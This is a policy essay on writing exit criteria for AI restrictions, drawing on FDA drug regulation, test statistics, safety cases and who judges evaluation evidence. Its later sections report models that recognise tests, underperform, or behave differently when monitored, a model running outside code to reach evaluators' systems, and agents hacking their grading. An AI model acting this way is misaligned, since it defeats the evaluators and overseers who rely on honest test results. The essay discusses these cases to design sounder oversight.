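In March 2019, Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

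The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval on the grounds that it reduced amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. FDA officials had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a proxy for benefit. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

Amyloid may have some value as a proxy, since lecanemab, a later drug that clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline. The problem for a drafter is that, after seeing the trial results, the FDA changed which outcome would justify approval. Companies that saw this had less reason to treat a failed primary endpoint as final.

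The FDA fairly often approves drugs that missed an endpoint set in advance. According to the website Live in the Future, an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that 21 of 210 drugs approved between 2018 and 2021 had missed a pivotal trial's primary endpoint. The FDA most often cited success in other studies, which can be a sound reason. In a third of the cases, it cited analyses devised after the fact, which is much more worrying for the reasons given above.

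Banning all departures from the protocol would force regulators to ignore good evidence that nobody planned for. A drafter can instead have the protocol list every proxy that may count, with its pass mark, and make any departure visible. The decider could still approve a product that fails, but would have to publish an explanation and label the decision an exception. Both sides would then agree that the product had failed its test, even if they disagreed about whether the exception was wise.

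### Restrictions that outlast the evidence

The FDA can also approve a drug but restrict who may prescribe or dispense it. These limits are easier to impose than to end.

In 2007, a combined analysis of earlier trials linked rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack. The FDA restricted access in 2010 and halted a large trial comparing the drug's heart risks with those of a rival, which cut off one source of evidence that might have ended the restriction. Independent researchers then re-examined the patient records from an older trial, though no existing rule required it, and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. This settled the question, and in November 2013 the FDA said it would lift the prescribing limits. It ended the rest of the special program two years later.

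The limits on clozapine lasted far longer. The drug can help people with schizophrenia when others have failed, but it sometimes causes a severe loss of white blood cells. From 1989, American patients could get it only with regular blood tests, which a central program later tracked. They needed a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then every month for as long as they took the drug, although most of the danger falls in the first few months. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program was no longer necessary for safe use, and the agency ended it in June 2025.

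The blood tests had a real purpose, and the FDA still recommends them. But the program also interrupted treatment when results were late and discouraged some doctors from prescribing the drug. Since 2007, the law has required companies to assess restrictions of this type periodically. It doesn't specify any finding that would oblige the FDA to end one, so a review could describe the program's burdens without changing it. An AI restriction with a review date also needs a stated condition for ending it, such as "this limit ends for users who have had 12 months without a serious incident, unless the regulator publishes evidence of continuing risk".

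### How far the comparison holds

The FDA's standard of substantial evidence concerns whether a drug works. Trials are good at detecting a benefit that many patients share, but much worse at ruling out a rare harm, and most exit criteria for AI require evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. A drafter who borrows the FDA's procedures will therefore still need to calculate the number of tests differently.

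AI tests also need a different kind of sample from drug trials. Drug trials enroll people who resemble future patients, and although bacteria evolve resistance, nobody redesigns a disease to defeat the treatment. AI models face adversaries who search for a request that gets past the safeguards and then share it. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations might occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. Tests therefore have to include skilled attackers, even if the model has a clean record with ordinary users.

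Most drug side effects fall on people who chose to take the drug and may benefit from it, so the FDA can usually weigh a patient's benefit against the same patient's risk. There are exceptions, such as opioids that patients sell or give away. The victims of an AI-assisted attack, however, might never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Early AI testing also can't always limit the danger to volunteers. A phase 1 drug trial exposes a few dozen people, but a thief could steal a dangerous AI model from the laboratory before its first formal evaluation. A hold modeled on the FDA's would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release, and regulators would have to specify which safety tests could continue.

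A drug stays the same after approval, partly because the manufacturer must report changes and get permission for major ones. But AI developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards. An AI approval should therefore name the model version and safeguards that the testers examined. Since 2022, medical device law has offered a way to avoid a full review of every update. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could use a similar plan for minor updates, with a new evaluation whenever a model gained a new tool or exceeded a stated score on a test of dangerous abilities.

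The FDA has had to adapt its methods where conventional trials are impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance for individualized treatments, some of which may have only a handful of patients. Under this guidance, evidence that a therapy corrected a known biological fault can partly replace a large trial. A safety argument for a one-of-a-kind AI system might similarly rely on evidence about its internal mechanisms, but researchers understand those far less well than they understand many single-gene diseases.

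Despite these differences, a regulator could still ask for a protocol first. The developer would file the model version, the planned attacks, the outcome that counts as failure, the pass mark and the analysis. The regulator would have 45 days to object, and would then be bound by the plan unless an important new scientific problem emerged. Both the plan and the result would be public, with dangerous details removed, so a developer could not quietly discard a failed test and run another. Late publication needs a penalty, because Kaplan found that the average delay in posting drug-study results exceeded the one-year legal limit. For AI, the penalty could be that the restriction stays in force until the developer has published every result under the plan.

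## Calculating how much testing is enough

A test protocol has to state how many trials the developer will run and how many failures are allowed. With too few trials, a dangerous system can pass by luck. If the rules on failures and retries are badly written, a safe system can fail, or a developer can repeat the test until a dangerous system happens to pass.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high *p* could still be. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

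*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is roughly 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The figure of 600 staged encounters in the Waymo example comes from the same formula, since 3/600 is one in 200.

The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit will pass such a test one time in 20. The chance that a system that has passed is dangerous also depends on what people knew about it beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 5%.

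A drafter also has to distinguish the rate testers observe from the rate they have demonstrated. One of the earlier invented pass marks for Anthropic's policy required monitors to catch at least 990 of 1,000 planted sabotage attempts. Monitors that catch exactly 990 have missed 1%, but their true miss rate could easily be as high as 1.7%. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch at least 996 of the 1,000.

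### Safe systems that fail the test

Now take a system that fails once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the limit of one in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure is

0.9999<sup>2995</sup> ≈ 74%.

About a quarter of the time, then, the restriction would stay on a system much safer than the criterion requires. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of passing would need a system that fails only about once in 58,000 trials. A zero-failure rule is therefore much harder to pass than its stated limit suggests, which may be why it appeals to people who want a restriction to last.

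Running more trials and allowing a few failures reduces this problem. In each row of the table, a system with a failure rate at the limit of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

Allowing two failures makes the test no easier for a borderline system to pass, but it roughly doubles the number of trials. The extra trials hardly matter if each one is a short conversation that a computer can grade. But if each trial needs a person in a laboratory for weeks, the drafter may have to accept a looser limit or a greater chance of keeping the restriction needlessly.

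Some failures are too serious to allow even once, so a drafter can set a separate limit for them. For example, a criterion might allow two harmful answers that a competent reader could have found in a textbook, but none that gives expert help toward a weapon.

### Retries and early stopping

A system exactly at the limit passes one attempt in 20. If the developer may try ten times and needs to pass only once, the chance of passing rises to

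1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

With no cap on attempts, the system will eventually pass. If ten companies each test one borderline system, there is the same 40% chance that at least one system passes.

The criterion should therefore require developers to register each attempt before it starts, and should count abandoned attempts. It should also require more clean trials for later attempts. One way is to give half of the 5% to the first attempt, half of the remainder to the second, and so on. The first attempt then takes 3,688 clean trials, and each later one takes about 693 more than the one before. The developer can retry as often as it likes, but a system that stays at the limit has less than a 5% chance of ever passing.

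The stricter mark still makes sense when developers fix faults between attempts, though they may object that each attempt then tests a new system. The extra attempt gives an unsafe system another chance to pass if the fix didn't work. If it did work, the developer only has to run several hundred more trials to meet the stricter mark.

Extending a test after a bad result has a similar effect to retrying. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 trials, sees a failure, and continues to 4,742, where the table allows one failure. After a second failure, it continues to 6,294. Each test would be sound if the developer had chosen it in advance, but a developer who moves from one to the next until the system passes will pass a borderline system about 9% of the time.

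A protocol can still allow testing to end early if it specifies the interim check in advance. For example, the system passes if it has no failures in the first 3,688 trials. Otherwise, testing continues to 5,570 trials, and the system passes if it has failed at most once. Under this plan, a borderline system passes about 4% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 trials passes about 90% of the time. The tester can stop at the second failure, because the system can no longer pass.

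### Why "no significant difference" is a poor exit criterion

Some dangers show up only in what people do with a model. To measure them, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. A finding of "no significant difference" between the groups may not be enough to end a restriction, because a small study can miss a real difference.

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the AI made no difference, and small studies seldom produce results surprising enough to count as significant. If three out of ten people succeed at a task with AI and one out of ten succeeds without it, the usual tests find no significant difference, even though the AI may have tripled the success rate. A developer therefore has the best chance of meeting a criterion of "no significant difference" if it runs the smallest study that would be accepted.

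A much larger trial had the same weakness. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

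Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

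The trial was uninformative on this outcome because so few people succeeded. The researchers had chosen its sample size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers later devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI gave a modest benefit, and caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are now well over a year old. A restriction written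 to end on a finding of "no significant difference" would have ended despite the signs of a benefit and these limitations.

### Stating a margin

The drafter can avoid this by stating the largest increase in danger that the decider will accept, known as the margin. The restriction ends only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase falls below the margin. A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail, so the developer has a reason to run a large one. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report on testing driverless cars, mentions a version of this called a non-inferiority test, in which a car would qualify if it was at most slightly worse than a human driver.

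The table applies four invented margins to the main outcome in the Hong trial. The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, not to rule one out, so the verdicts are only illustrations.

| The restriction ends if AI | Upper end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| adds less than 5 points to the success rate | 6.9 points | Stays |
| adds less than 10 points | 6.9 points | Ends |
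| less than doubles the success rate | 2.62 times | Stays |
| less than triples it | 2.62 times | Ends |

The second and third rows give different results for the same data. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a ten-point margin would let the rate rise to 16.6%, about two and a half times as high. The criterion should therefore specify both the size of the margin and whether it is a difference or a ratio.

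An exit criterion should also say which participants' results count. On one task, growing cells, the AI group's advantage fell just short of significance when the analysis included all 153 people (*P* = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (*P* = 0.025). Both analyses are defensible, so a developer and its critics could each choose the one that suited them after seeing the results.

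Trials need more participants when the margin is narrower. If 6% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point increase. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples that number. The 153 participants in the Hong trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, using more than 22,000 hours of laboratory time in total. A trial with 560 people would need almost four times as many hours.

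Bad guesses about the success rate are harder to plan for. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, which was also far too high. One remedy is to fix the number of successes in advance instead of the number of participants, and recruit until the trial reaches that number. This protects the precision of the result, but the protocol then needs a final date and a rule for what happens if too few people have succeeded by then.

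### Harms too rare to test for

The number of trials needed grows as the acceptable failure rate shrinks, and for the worst harms it soon becomes impractical. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

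That is the easiest version, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. A larger fleet shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the mileage. The human baseline also shifts during the test. Deaths from human driving fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Search engines keep changing too, which affects any criterion that compares an AI model with "what a person could do using a search engine". The drafter should specify the year or version of the baseline.

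Injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so the corresponding test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A drafter can therefore test for a more common harm and argue that the rate of the rare one will rise and fall with it, though this makes the common harm a proxy.

Software that must almost never fail needs even more testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement like those for aircraft controls, of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

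The two NASA researchers also checked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each remaining bug appears more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

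AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can establish extreme reliability for a system if it handles few inputs and can be run much faster than real time. A developer can put three million short conversations through a model, and a clean record would show a failure rate below one in a million. But a person or a program has to judge every answer, and if that grader catches only 80% of failures, the 2,995 clean trials required rise to 3,744. And if each trial is a month-long research project, the tester gets only one trial a month from each copy of the model.

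Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. These positions are closer than they sound. A drafter can reasonably demand test evidence for a failure rate of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000 if trials are inexpensive. A drafter who demands it for one in a billion has in practice written a permanent ban, and would do better to say so.

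### When trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions that matter. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that their calculation assumes the car and the way people use it don't change. AI tests can violate these assumptions in several ways, and running more trials of the same kind won't fix any of them.

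A developer might generate 3,000 near-duplicate test requests by changing the names and wording in 30 templates. If the model treats every version of a template alike, the developer has run only 30 trials, and zero failures would rule out only a failure rate above about 9.5% of situations. The protocol should specify how many distinct situations the test includes and who writes them.

Adaptive attackers create a larger problem, because their requests are not random draws from ordinary use. According to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its attackers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This suggests measuring the effort it takes to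 break the safeguards, as well as the share of requests that get through.

But hours of unsuccessful attack also give only an upper bound on the success rate. If experts attack for 2,000 hours and find nothing, and their chance of success is the same every hour, their success rate could still be as high as about once in every 670 hours. If 10,000 equally skilled people then spent an hour each on the released model, up to about 15 of them might succeed, and if even one posts the method online, others can use it. The drafter should estimate how many attackers the model will face after release before deciding how long the test should last.

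A changed model also needs new evidence, even if the change repairs a fault that the test exposed. The simplest rule is to restart the count after any change, though a plan filed in advance, like the one for medical devices, could allow a shorter test for minor updates.

*Models that recognize tests* are the most direct problem for this calculation. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 300 of the 2,995 clean trials were then informative, so the upper bound is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials give no information about how it behaves outside tests. Nobody can yet measure the share of recognized tests reliably enough to correct for it.

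The evidence on this point has worsened. A late-2025 AISI report found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but found no sign of them doing so unprompted, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Their report also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses evidence from tests the institute ran before models were released, which is when an exit criterion would usually apply.

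Models also cheat on tests. In one AISI evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection tool may miss some cases. An exit criterion should also treat such counts as lower bounds, and should void a trial if an investigator finds that the model passed by cheating.

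Testers can make it less likely that the model will recognize a test by using real requests from past users, with private details removed. They can also compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior during a limited release. If the model fails noticeably more often in real use, the earlier passes should no longer count. These measures reduce the problem but don't show that it is gone.

### What a safety case adds

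When testing alone cannot demonstrate the required failure rate, the developer has to combine it with other evidence. A safety case can do this by explaining things a test score can't establish, such as why 3,000 test requests resemble the ones the model will receive, or why a thief could not reach the weights.

Safety cases often reach a very low probability by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer, and each misses fewer than one in 100 such requests. The developer can show this by testing each one 299 times without a miss, which takes fewer than 900 trials in all. If the three fail independently, fewer than one dangerous request in a million gets past all of them.

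The weakness is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then taking a vote among the outputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI filter and an AI monitor could easily miss the same requests too, particularly if the developer built both from the same model. In the worst case, whatever gets past one layer gets past all three, and the true rate is one in 100. Testers should therefore attack the layers together and count how often requests get through all of them, although a joint test can't directly confirm a rate as low as one in a million without millions of trials.

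The multiplication is easier to defend when the layers work in different ways. Clever wording might fool a monitor that reads a model's output, but it has no effect on a computer with no network connection. Engineers still have to show that the connection is absent.

A good safety case can also reduce the number of trials needed. Take the earlier example of a decider who should wait until the probability of danger falls below 1%. For simplicity, suppose that a system either fails once in 1,000 trials or practically never fails. If the decider starts out thinking the two are equally likely, it takes 4,593 clean trials to get below 1%. If a convincing safety case has already lowered the chance that the system is the kind that fails to 10%, it takes 2,397.

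People who distrust the developer will not accept the 10%. They may be right, since the arithmetic doesn't show whether an argument deserved to convince anyone. The drafter can settle this beforehand by fixing the discount, for example by reducing the required trials by a third if a named panel accepts the case by a two-thirds vote. Or the drafter can give no discount and require the full number of trials regardless of the case.

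A safety case cannot replace a test that the developer could have run. If an argument depends on a filter stopping 99% of dangerous requests, and testing that takes an afternoon, the decider should ask for the result. For each assumption that nobody can test in advance, the developer should state in the safety case what finding would refute it. For example, a claim that the model behaves the same whether or not it is observed might lapse if the model's failure rate in the first 10,000 audited real uses is more than double its rate in the tests. Supporters and skeptics can then both check whether the claim still stands.

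## Deciding who judges the evidence, by when, and who may change the criteria

A protocol can specify the number of trials and the failures allowed, but somebody has to rule on the result. The judge may have a stake in the outcome, may never rule, or may change the pass mark after seeing partial results. The drafter therefore has to name the judge, set a date for the ruling, and limit who can change the criteria.

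### Five possible judges

A judge needs access to the model and the company's records, the competence to interpret them, and independence from anyone who gains from the verdict. Most judges have some reason to favor one verdict.

| Judge | Access | Competence | Independence | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Highest on its own models | None | Yes, because a no delays revenue |
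| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weak if the developer can hire another | Yes, to win the next contract |
| An evaluator embedded in the company | Close to an employee's | High, but few organizations qualify | Moderate, if the company can end the arrangement | Yes, to stay welcome; no, if its reputation depends on finding faults |
| A regulator | Whatever the law compels | Often short of specialists | Free of the company, exposed to politicians | No after an accident; yes in a race with another country |
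| An expert council | Only what others pass on | High, but part-time | Depends on who appoints it | Toward its members' earlier public positions |

How much the choice of judge matters depends on the criterion. Almost anyone can judge whether 2,995 trials produced a failure, as long as the records are accurate. If the criterion is "a strong argument", two competent judges could disagree, so whoever appoints the judge may in effect decide the outcome.

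The argument against letting the developer judge the evidence applies even if the developer acts in good faith. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues against letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a $30 trillion market. A chief executive who sincerely fears AI would still have to explain a long delay to shareholders.

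A paid outside judge still has a conflict of interest if it wants the developer to hire it again. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and that leaked in October 2026, would let a developer pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule prevents the developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year. The draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

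Shopping around can defeat even auditors who are individually fairly strict. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try all five and publish only the best report has a

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%

chance of getting a pass.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment on auditors who checked factories for pollution. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. A drafter could copy the random assignment and the central pool almost unchanged, though AI models are harder to recheck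 than smokestacks.

A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for business, but it may still judge by criteria that outsiders can't see. In August 2026, the US government briefed leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but did not make the rules public, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that weren't briefed can't prepare for the review, and the public can't tell whether a reviewed model passed. The government does have some access to models through agreements it signed in May to test those from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

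Of the five, an expert council is the least able to investigate on its own, and officials can ignore its advice, as the FDA ignored its advisory committee when it approved aducanumab. A council may be more useful for approving changes to the criteria, which takes judgment but little access.

No candidate has all the qualities needed, so splitting the work is usually best. An evaluator inside the company can produce the evidence, and an outside body can compare it with a published pass mark.

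### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic also splits the work, but keeps the decision inside the company. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, company experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward. The trust's members are outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

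The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, receives reports of violations and proposes amendments. Anthropic has limited this conflict of interest a little by letting staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by requiring that a board member be able to receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

The board and the trust must approve a risk report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. Requiring more approvals for this argument than for others makes sense, since a company could use it to justify almost anything once a rival had behaved badly. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role, so the two officials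 who rely on it will probably decide.

Outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether the first condition is met. The second is better drafted, because any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can decide that it is met. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on similar companies for their income.

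Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The public might therefore not see the criticism until 37 days after the board got the report, and the executives would have approved it even earlier. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report. Even then, reviewers could publish their disagreement but could not stop a release.

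A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so a badly reasoned decision would pass if the right people made it on time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund conclude in their GovAI assessment that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". They suggest requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level, which would take little effort. Board approval would improve accountability but make the decision only partly independent, because directors also answer to shareholders.

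### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. One of Amodei's reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets and tried to hack their grading system. An auditor who saw only the final scores might have missed this behavior.

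Outside evaluators are well placed to check an exit criterion that depends on internal records, such as the date a training run started. Amodei also wants them to confirm that companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe. That is much harder to check, because even an evaluator with access to every log has no definition of "adequate".

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for a government that can order the bank to change. A company that grants evaluators access voluntarily can withdraw it, perhaps just when they have found a problem. A drafter could require the company to give 90 days' notice before ending access and to let the evaluators publish why they think it should continue.

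Supervisors can find a problem without anyone acting on it, even when they have legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks. An embedded evaluator's finding should therefore have a fixed consequence, such as keeping a restriction in force until the company fixes the fault or the decider overrules the finding in writing.

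The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed in late September, encourages similar oversight across the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board supervision. It does not create legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a signatory could release a model after a damning audit without breaking the law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

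### The power to block a model

Someone has to be able to call a halt after a bad finding. In the second part of his essay, Amodei includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in his outline for federal legislation. He writes that risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

A leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, published by Politico on October 16, shows one way to specify who judges the evidence. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.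 Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and prove its case.

The draft defines the size of the harm exactly but its probability much more vaguely. A 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, but a judge might not call it imminent, while a near-certainty of 51 serious injuries next week would easily qualify. A threshold meant for rare catastrophes needs to state a probability and a time period as well as a number of casualties, for example "at least a 1% chance within 12 months".

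The bill would put the burden of proof almost entirely on the government. Hashim says the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (*K* in the earlier notation). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (*L*).

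One good reason to involve a court is that a government could block a company's models to punish the company for annoying it. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly because "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. Another is that a judge can stop an agency from stubbornly keeping a restriction. But a court may not rule before a model leaks, and the draft would stop any other agency or official from suspending the model in the meantime. One compromise would let Commerce block a model immediately for 14 days, after which the block would end unless a court extended it.

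A blocking order needs its own exit criterion, with a test the developer can pass, because the standard for imposing a block can't simply be reversed to end it.

Anthropic has said it will revise the language in its draft bill that would override state AI laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called that language "not precise enough" and said the bill did not include everything the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced by the second point because lawmakers treat a circulated bill as its author's request.

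### Deadlines and defaults

The deadline for a ruling should apply to something the public can see. In June 2026, Trump signed an order requiring officials to finish the federal review framework by August 1. An official told Semafor that they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If the order had required publication by August 1, anyone could have checked whether officials had complied.

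A deadline also has to fit the speed of AI development. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The drafter should therefore give evidence an expiry date, so that a ruling in December can't rest entirely on tests of a model from January.

If the deadline passes without a ruling, the default rule applies. A missed deadline is not evidence about the danger, so it doesn't change the probability of danger. Suppose that probability is 5%. If lifting the restriction too early would be 50 times as harmful as keeping it needlessly, the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2%, so the restriction should stay. But if the company can switch the model off within a day, lifting too early might be only five times as harmful. The break-even probability is then 1/6, or about 17%, so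 the restriction should lapse.

Whoever prefers the outcome that follows a missed deadline has a reason to stall. If the restriction stays by default, a nervous regulator can put off deciding. If it lapses, the developer can submit 40,000 pages a week before the deadline, too late for the regulator to review them. Rules like those for clinical holds address late submissions by starting the clock only when the response is complete. To address delay by the regulator, the drafter could name a second decider in advance, who would take over after a missed deadline and have perhaps 15 days to rule on the same evidence.

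### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied several of these ideas to ChatGPT in 2023. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to describe its remedies, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy.

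The Garante didn't say in its original order what would end the restriction. On April 11, after talks with OpenAI, it issued a list of measures, most of them due by April 30, and said it would suspend the order if OpenAI carried them out. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after shutting it off.

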